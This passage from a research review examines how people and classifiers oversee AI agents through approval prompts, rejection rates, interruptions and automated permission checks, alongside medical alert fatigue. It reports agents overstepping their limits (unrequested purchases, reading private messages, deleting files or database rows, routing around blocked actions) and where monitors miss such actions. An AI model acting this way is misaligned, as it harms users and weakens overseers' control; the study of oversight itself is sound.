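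Hossain and colleagues are also uncertain about the benefit of the linked summary. After adjustment, people who used it approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the full log, but the 95% credible interval includes no effect, running from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They had not preregistered the analysis, and they describe it as exploratory. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and there is only weak evidence that organising them helps. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

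More information also has a drawback when most requests are harmless. Suppose 2% of 10,000 requests are bad and people still reject bad and good requests at the same rates. Replacing the short description with the linked summary would stop about 62 more bad requests but also about 570 more good ones. With either interface, only about 10% of the rejected requests would be bad. Those rejection rates would probably change, because people change their criterion when bad proposals become rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger in that case.

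### Fewer prompts and more approvals

A company worried about approval fatigue may try to reduce the number of prompts, hoping that people will examine the remaining ones more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of handling permissions, two of which reduced the number of prompts. The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and planning a trip.

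The user's goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet. Yan calls these seven overreach and counts them as actions the permission system should block.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach, allowed 94.1% of the required actions, and wrongly rejected the other 5.9%. A rejection therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is almost twice the ratios in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were too different to conclude that these people were better reviewers.

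The ratio also depends on what counts as bad. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Excluding that action raises the catch rate to 68% and the ratio to 11.5. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that such answers reflect personal preferences. The researchers asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a model to predict the answers. Its accuracy was 85% when its inputs included each person's earlier answers and 67% when they did not. A refusal can therefore provide information about the person as well as the proposal, even when nobody is tired or in a hurry.

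#### People who set their own rules

Another 35 participants first set four rules, which determined whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete something, or read private data automatically, only after asking, or never. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt.

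The two percentages cover different sets of proposals. Someone firmly against letting the assistant read private messages could choose "never", and the assistant would block the action without a prompt. The 66.8% therefore leaves out refusals that would have counted in the other group. Of the 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 led to prompts. If people would have refused most of the actions that skipped the prompt, the approval rate would have been higher in this group even if everyone had the same opinions as in the other group.

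This can explain only part of the difference. If participants had refused all 46 of the missing actions, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), well above 40.3%. The approval rate was also higher for actions that rules rarely removed. For example, 31 of the 35 people saw the prompt about posting publicly that the user was travelling, and 15 of them approved it (48%), compared with 7 of 34 (21%) in the group that answered every prompt. If the four who didn't see the prompt had all refused, the rate would still have been 43%.

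The people in the two groups may also have differed. Yan assigned participants at random at first but later recruited more people only for the group that set rules. These later recruits didn't create the difference, because in the original random sample, people who set rules also blocked 25 points less overreach than those who answered every prompt. But dropouts could have contributed to it. The original sample contains 34 people who answered every prompt, 44 in a group with an automated check, and 16 who set rules. If the assignment was meant to be even, a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. Some people may have given up when they had to write rules, which would leave a more patient or agreeable group.

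Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk, or they may have changed their minds when they saw a specific and useful-looking action. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that were of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. Those approvals may have been careless, or the participants may have sincerely changed their minds.

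#### A cleaner test of fewer prompts

The group with the automated check allows a better comparison, because everyone in it saw all seven overreach actions. A language model had already allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the person. Yan told these participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so a prompt was also a kind of warning. If fewer prompts make people more careful, this group should have blocked more overreach than the group with 18 prompts. It blocked slightly less (53.9% compared with 59.6%), though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

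The people with fewer prompts spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but this may be only because the automated check had removed the easiest decisions. As in Baysari and colleagues' experiment with students, more time per prompt was not associated with better answers.

The automated check also lowered the likelihood ratio for a rejection. The completion rate of 96.9% implies that people in this group refused 15 of the 132 required actions they saw, or 11.4%, which gives a ratio of 4.7, less than half that for people who saw every action. The drop need not reflect worse judgment, because the check had removed the required actions that hardly anyone would refuse, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, and left the ones that involved spending or deleting. A rejected action was more likely to be overreach in this group (92%) than in the group that answered every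 prompt (87%), because overreach made up seven of its ten prompts. Comparing likelihood ratios before and after software filters out the easy cases can therefore be misleading.

Yan's results are evidence against the idea that people automatically take more care when they see fewer prompts, but cutting prompts could still help a developer who answers hundreds of them a day. Participants took about 11 minutes to complete the whole study, so they probably had little fatigue to recover from. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, with two practice requests and 12 real ones. Neither study is long enough to test the effects of workload. Both show how people answer when they are fairly fresh and answering prompts is their only task.

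This may explain much of the gap between their catch rates and Anthropic's. Another likely reason is that bad proposals were rarer in Anthropic's test. They made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 39% of the actions in Yan's, whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 ordinary prompts. Anthropic's testers also had to write code. Repetition alone can't account for the difference, because even the testers' early catch rate of 17% is far below the 45% that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers managed with the least informative prompt.

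### Checking an agent's finished work

Some agents work alone for a long time, so a person can reject their work only at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display helps people find errors at that stage. Their agent searches the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Each participant used both the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps, and a new one with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

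Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The gain came entirely from false rejections, which fell from two to none. With so few false rejections, the likelihood ratio is too uncertain to be useful. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

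The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. It relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to that requirement. A display that repeats the agent's mistake gives people no new reason to reject it. Hossain and colleagues' interfaces instead took the history from a separate record of what the agent had done. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

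The programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* had a similar result. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they handed over code that still had one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The share fixed rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

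In some of the experiment's tasks, the agent's code visibly failed its tests. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. A visible failure may therefore make people more careful for just one task, although the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

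Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. Between the halves, the experimenters showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Either this feedback or practice could explain the improvement, and whichever it was outweighed any fatigue from the first three tasks. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, caught less as their sessions went on. They received many more prompts, and the swapped command had no consequences that could have alerted them to a mistake.

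### What people say about their own answers

The practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The two groups are different people, and someone can read a command carefully without seeing what is wrong with it. But if about half of the testers had read every prompt carefully, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean that most of those careful readers also approved a clearly dangerous command.

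The survey also suggests that inattention may be selective. About 77% of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, they examine dangerous commands more often than harmless ones, and their rejections are more informative than the simple mixture model implies. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that should have drawn closer attention, which gives some reason to doubt that respondents behave as they reported.

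People may also behave differently in a study than at home. For *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before testing a new permission system. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "always allow" button just to make prompts go away. In the experiment, the same people chose "always allow" for only 13% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. They may have been more careful because they were being studied, or a few short tasks may not have produced enough prompts to annoy them. The experiment didn't measure how many bad proposals they caught, so it can't show whether those who kept answering prompts one at a time were reading them.

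## Records of coding agents in everyday use

In ordinary work, developers use agents on their own code and can lose files if they approve the wrong command. The companies that make coding agents, and a few independent researchers, have published figures on how often these developers reject proposals and how they otherwise respond. The records cover far more people than the experiments do. But nobody planted bad proposals in them, so they don't show how often developers should have rejected one.

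### The approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. If both figures measure the same thing, the rejection rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users are approving by reflex, though it acknowledges that most commands are probably safe. The rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention, because a careful reviewer with an excellent agent and an inattentive reviewer with a poor one can both approve 97% of commands. The agent may also have improved between March and August, which would lower the rejection rate even if users stayed the same.

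Some rejections reflect a standing rule more than a judgment about one command. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56% of practitioners said they would never give an agent administrator access, and 23% said they would never let it delete anything. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete a file and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the file by hand. The log then records a rejection even though the developer agreed with the action and carried it out. Rules like this raise both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate, and a rejection based on one is evidence about the type of command more than about the particular command.

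### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also draft a plan and ask the user to approve it before work starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. But plans may also contain more to object to, and users may reject a plan to have it revised. Users also see fewer plans than permission prompts, so they may have more patience for them.

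Some evidence suggests that the same person can review one kind of proposal carefully and another carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This criterion is easy to meet because one type of action is enough, and the survey compared actions with finished code rather than with plans. The result still makes it plausible that people pay more attention to some kinds of proposal than to others.

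Plans are rarer than commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The agents in these sessions ran more than 900,000 shell commands and submitted 2,966 plans, or about one plan for every 300 commands. Many commands run without an approval prompt, but developers still have far fewer chances to form a habit of approving plans than of approving commands.

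A plan also contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough reason to reject it. Suppose a user objects to each decision in a plan as often as to a single command, 3% of the time, and that the objections are independent. A plan with 16 decisions would have a 39% chance of rejection (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if the user paid equal attention to plans and commands. Users also care about the decisions in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user may therefore reject a competent plan because they wanted something else.

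The logs give some support to the idea that users reject plans to edit them. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, submitting a plan accounts for only 0.1% of the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. They conclude that users often redirect the agent after it finishes planning but before it changes any code. Going by their counts, users stopped the agent at very roughly a third to a half of its plans, in line with Anthropic's 39%.

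Users often want to edit something they left out of the request. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to what an agent had done. In 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left an important gap. For example, an agent asked for "pagination" might build a page that scrolls forever when the developer wanted numbered pages. A plan lets the developer spot such a gap early, when it is still easy to fix. Rejecting the plan shows that it didn't match the developer's wishes, but not that anything in it was dangerous or badly made.

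Attention, faults and editing probably all contribute to the 39%, but the published rates don't show how much each contributes. An experimenter could put the same flaw, such as deleting shared branches, in a plan for some users and in a single command for others. If users caught it more often in the plan, that would be good evidence that they examine plans more closely.

### Users who stop answering prompts

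Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. One way is to write an allow-rule, a setting that lets commands of a certain form run without approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. An interpreter can run whatever code the agent gives it, so the second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first. If both percentages are shares of all active users, as seems likely, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run almost anything.

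Users can also bypass permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions start that way. 62% of users have at some time bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure includes people who did so only once, so it overstates how many have stopped reviewing.

Allow-rules change the rejection rate even when the user stays just as careful. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts, approves all 60 that are for Python commands, and rejects three of the other 40. The rejection rate is 3%. After the developer allows all Python commands, the same three rejections come from 40 prompts, and the rate rises to 7.5%. The log now contains no answers about Python commands, although these can do as much damage as any others.

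If users who dislike prompts are also the least careful reviewers, their departure from the rejection data should also raise the rejection rate. But Anthropic's reported rate fell while allow-rules were spreading. Either something else lowered it, such as better proposals or less attention, or the users who left were not the careless ones. Cautious users may, for instance, have moved to the automated check that Anthropic introduced in March. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22% of respondents said they refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time. People like them will make up a growing share of the rejection data, and their answers may be a poor guide to how everyone else would respond.

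Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The increase may come partly from growing trust and partly from new users learning how to change a default. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start.

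None of these records measures how busy the user was, and the closest substitute is the difficulty of the task. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. If a heavier workload has the same effect as a harder task, it may change which proposals people see at least as much as how they answer them.

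The move to automated checks will make future rejection rates hard to compare with the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject. Claude Code's automated check goes back to asking the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Prompts from those sessions probably include many more bad proposals than ordinary prompts do. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar check for Cursor, another coding tool. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but the agent often finds another way to proceed, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. Although the 4% is close to Claude Code's 3%, it is a program's rejection rate and covers only actions that Cursor's other safeguards had not already dealt with.

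### Interruptions

A user who has stopped answering prompts can still interrupt the agent while it works. Claude Code users with about 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

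Experienced users may plausibly interrupt more turns because they watch more closely, but longer turns could produce the same increase. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* reports that the agent takes about five actions after a message from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. If users have a constant 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of nine-action turns, even if they watch no more closely during the longer ones. The comparison is loose because the paper's experts are people who know the subject of the task well, not necessarily those with the most sessions. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The interruption figures group users by experience, so those who interrupt most are not necessarily those who approve everything automatically.

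An interruption and a denied prompt have something important in common. The agent carries on unless the user objects, so a user who isn't paying attention produces few of either. In the mixture model, this is the condition under which inattention makes rejections rarer but not less informative. But a user can interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions:

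| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore had no clear connection to a fault in the agent's work. The share clearly connected to a fault could be between about a sixth and four-fifths, depending on the unlisted reasons and on how many users were only adding context. Without a similar breakdown for denied prompts, we can't say whether an interruption or a denial is the better sign of a bad proposal.

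Interruptions and denials provide different information. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to update a project's README, its introductory file. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The interruption rejected the agent's whole approach, whereas denying the first installation command might only have led the agent to try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let users who deny a request specify whether they are rejecting the single action or the whole approach. However, a denial refers to one identifiable action and comes before that action takes effect, while an interruption may come after a file has been deleted.

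Approvals are also slightly more informative than the absence of an interruption, because they show that somebody was at the keyboard. A user who doesn't interrupt may be watching and satisfied, or may be away.

### Objections outside the permission log

Developers object far more often in conversation than at permission prompts. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But users pushed back in about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. A developer who approves nearly every command may still reject much of the agent's work.

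These objections do not always indicate a serious fault. In 38% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for instance by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. About 90% of the episodes required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. The 90% figure is rough, because the language model that graded severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of the cases they checked. A company searching these objections for dangerous actions would mostly find misunderstandings and ignored preferences.

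Objections are also difficult to identify from a transcript. Tang and colleagues had a language model extract 29,896 possible episodes and then check each one against the conversation, and 46% failed. In some that failed, the model considered the agent's action wrong but the developer had not complained about it. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes as genuine, so the second check made the data much more reliable.

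Both datasets miss some of the clearest rejections. Tang and colleagues could not count developers who silently discarded the agent's work or rewrote it themselves. Baumann and colleagues compared the agents' code with what developers finally saved and found that 59% of it survived, though some of the rest was code that the agent had replaced. Even this comparison misses developers who gave up on a session and saved nothing, because the logging tool publishes only sessions linked to saved code. The sample is also narrow, since all of the developers chose to share their logs and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The two studies also overlap, because Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data.

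### Harm that got past the user

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred with manual approval and with the automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

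The difference might come from how the pipeline selects sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 manual and 100,000 automated sessions, and the pipeline flags 63 of each that contain serious harm. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because they are longer and contain more that looks suspicious, the share is 2.4%, although the amount of harm is the same. Ruling this out would require knowing how many sessions of each kind the pipeline examined and how many it flagged.

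Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience, caution or the kind of work they did. Broad allow-rules remain active in manual mode, but the automated check ignores them, so some of the 6.3% may come from commands that ran without a prompt. Anthropic's planted-command experiment is better evidence that people miss dangerous commands, because each tester was shown one. The flagged sessions show that serious unrequested harm happens in real work under manual approval, but not what share of harmful actions users catch, because they don't show how many users refused.

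*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving them individually, and in 31 the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do. Six reports fall into both groups, so the paper attributes at least 74 of the 105 to automatic approval and not to an uninformative prompt. One Cursor user, for example, switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

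Some of the 105 reports don't describe accidents. Of the full 290, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. Most came from public issue trackers, where people post about failures but have little reason to post about a command they read and refused, so the reports can't show how often review works. They do suggest that when review fails, the user has often already stopped reviewing. In those cases, a log of rejections contains nothing from the user when the damage happened.

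## Trials of changes to prompts and alerts

Records of ordinary work can show that people's answers changed, but seldom why. In an intervention study, researchers change something, such as the number of alerts, and observe how people respond. Removing useless alerts should help if doctors are overloaded, and a new design should help if they dismiss alerts by habit. If they already judge each alert on its merits, neither change should affect how they treat the alerts that remain.

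### Removing unnecessary alerts

Override rates are a poor test of whether removing alerts has worked. Suppose a hospital shows its doctors 1,000 alerts, 900 of them bad. The doctors dismiss 80% by reflex and judge the rest like the attentive reviewer in the mixture model. The hospital then switches off 800 of the bad alerts.

| | Override rate | Good alerts overridden (of 100) | Likelihood ratio of an override | Overrides that are right |
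|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 81 | 1.19 | 91% |
| After, doctors still dismiss 80% by reflex | 89% | 81 | 1.19 | 54% |
| After, doctors dismiss only 20% by reflex | 54% | 24 | 3.5 | 78% |

In the middle row, doctors accept 11.5% of alerts, up from 5.5%, although they pay no more attention than before. A much smaller share of their overrides is also correct, because there are fewer bad alerts to override. Only their responses to the 100 good alerts show whether their attention has recovered.

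A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units came close to measuring this. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients then received 12% to 14% fewer of these combinations. Doctors also monitored more of the remaining ones appropriately, and stays in intensive care became shorter. The trial counted the combinations patients received rather than doctors' responses to alerts, so better alerts alone can't explain the result. But only five of the nine units had shown interaction alerts before. The trial presumably introduced alerts in the other four, and new alerts can change prescribing without reducing alert fatigue.

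Removing poor alerts doesn't guarantee careful answers to the rest. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out many unimportant warnings, yet reviewers found that about a third of the overrides they checked were wrong.

#### Machine-learned alerts

Newer systems learn from past prescriptions which orders look unusual, so they raise far fewer alerts than a fixed list of rules. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested one such system, MedGuard. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55% of them. Accepting an alert sometimes meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the treatment unchanged. The acceptance rate is high for medical alerts, but the study had no comparison group, so the rate could be due to better alerts, more attentive doctors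 or an easy way to comply.

The same paper reports that another system, MedAware, raised alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions in a hospital ward and that doctors accepted 43% of them. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a favourable account of several hospitals' projects, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the old system did. The new alerts were five times as relevant and "caused over 8 times as many prescribing changes". That last figure is probably per alert, because eight times as many changes in total would make each alert some 800 times as likely to change a prescription, which is hard to believe. If it is per alert, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, so Sheba lost many changes that the old alerts used to prompt. The comparison doesn't show how many of those had protected a patient.

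MedAware adds new alerts as well as filtering. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid. Suppose 80% of the alerts were also good on the ward where doctors accepted 43%. Of every 100 alerts, doctors would have overridden 57, including at most 20 bad ones and therefore at least 37 of the 80 good ones. The likelihood ratio of an override would then be at most 2.2. This estimate combines figures from different hospitals, and a valid alert may still concern a risk that the doctor has already dealt with. Even so, a hospital that improves its alerts shouldn't assume that the remaining overrides are well judged.

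#### Fewer prompts from agents

Software companies can reduce permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but notes that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* instead reuses earlier consent. It asks again only when an action goes beyond what the user has already allowed, and 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a new prompt.

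Neither figure shows whether people examine the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's short experiment, people who saw fewer prompts didn't catch more overreach than people who saw more prompts. No trial has tested this with tired developers.

### Ranks, roles and reasons

Hospitals can also keep an alert and change how it appears or who receives it. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 papers on such designs and compared 22 studies that tracked changes to prescriptions, not just clicks. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them and 61.57% when the advice reached them in another way.

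Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only alternative that appeared to raise acceptance. In four studies, a pharmacist received the alert, decided whether it mattered and then advised the prescriber. Hussain and colleagues suggest this may work because pharmacists give advice more politely than a pop-up can, prescribers are used to consulting them, and they filter out irrelevant advice. If filtering is the main reason, prescribers may be receiving better proposals rather than judging them better. The pharmacists' alerts also covered particular areas, such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Since expert reviewers have judged most overrides of kidney alerts wrong, higher acceptance of those alerts is probably an improvement. But the apparent rise in acceptance comes from looking at a plot of a few studies, and nobody randomised hospitals between the designs.

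If habit is the problem, ranking alerts by risk should help, because severe warnings then look different from the ones doctors routinely dismiss. Some systems interrupt the doctor only for the most serious alerts and show the others quietly on the screen. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that ranking interaction alerts by severity increased compliance, but they saw no such advantage across the studies they reviewed. Overall acceptance is a poor test of ranking, however, because the rate may not change if doctors heed more of the severe alerts and fewer of the trivial ones, even though their overrides have become more informative. Hussain and colleagues also excluded papers that had changed a whole alert system but reported only the most urgent alerts, because authors might have picked their best results. This may also have removed some of the relevant evidence.

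Requiring a reason makes overriding an alert slower than accepting it. In the mixture model, this could change the default response. A doctor who isn't paying attention might cancel the order to avoid filling in a form. Overrides would then become more informative and acceptances less so, and patients would sometimes go without a drug they need. There is no sign of this in the review, where acceptance didn't appear to rise when systems required a reason.

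Doctors asked why they are overriding an alert may learn to give the quickest reason. Hussain and colleagues cite an audit that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where a prescriber had overridden an alert by promising to monitor the patient.

Blocking the order altogether is even riskier. Hussain and colleagues note that alerts doctors could not easily override have sometimes delayed potentially life-saving treatment.

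*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) found no multi-site randomised trial of ranking, required reasons or machine-learned suppression that had harm from drugs as its main outcome. Its literature search ended in March 2024.

### Committing to a view first

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with a machine more often if they see its answer before forming their own. One remedy is to withhold the recommendation until the person has recorded a judgment. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations helped only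 when checking the machine's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

However, in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to approve by default.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could answer. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and their final decisions became more accurate, so they were probably not just rejecting more of everything. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists forced delay among several remedies that failed to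 improve detection of rare targets in one set of experiments.

Asking people to form their own view first suits approval prompts better than medical alerts. A doctor who receives an alert has usually committed to a view by entering the order, and may override the alert to defend it. A developer typically has no opinion about a command until the prompt appears. Asking developers to form one before every command would be impractical in a session with hundreds of prompts, but it might work for plans or a few risky actions.

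*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Users can turn off an agent's prompts, so a design that makes them answer more carefully could still lead them to examine fewer proposals.

### A classifier for routine approvals

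Anthropic's automated check replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary, which Anthropic removed so that persuasive reasons for a bad action could not affect the decision.

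The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and for 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
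|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If 50 of 10,000 actions are overeager, the fast filter alone would block about 47 of them, along with 846 benign actions. With the slower second stage added, the check would miss about five more of the overeager actions but block only about 40 benign ones.

These rates give a block a likelihood ratio of about 200 (83 ÷ 0.4), far above the attentive reviewer's 16. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss those more often too.

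Ordinary traffic also consists mostly of easy cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. About four in five unauthorised actions got through. Among the actions the classifier evaluated, it blocked authorised ones about as often as unauthorised ones, so a block on these tasks carried almost no information about whether the action was authorised. Ji and colleagues stress that the workload is different and that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Turan got a similar result with a simpler guard on a hard set of actions. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to escalate nearly all of the safe ones.

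In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A careless approval can therefore do damage when the command runs and again if the classifier treats it as consent to a later command.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In August 2026, it reported that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after a round of simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic's case for the check rests partly on its planted-command test, in which the classifier caught far more than the testers did. But Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users seem to agree,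 since 14 of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* said they would use such a mode only for low-stakes tasks.

### The prompts that still reach a person

A classifier changes which proposals people see. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 actions are bad, the classifier has Anthropic's published error rates, and a person can approve or reject each action it blocks. The table compares the attentive reviewer with the developer who examines one prompt in five and approves the rest.

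| Arrangement | Prompts | Bad actions that run | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person answers everything | 10,000 | 40 | 490 |
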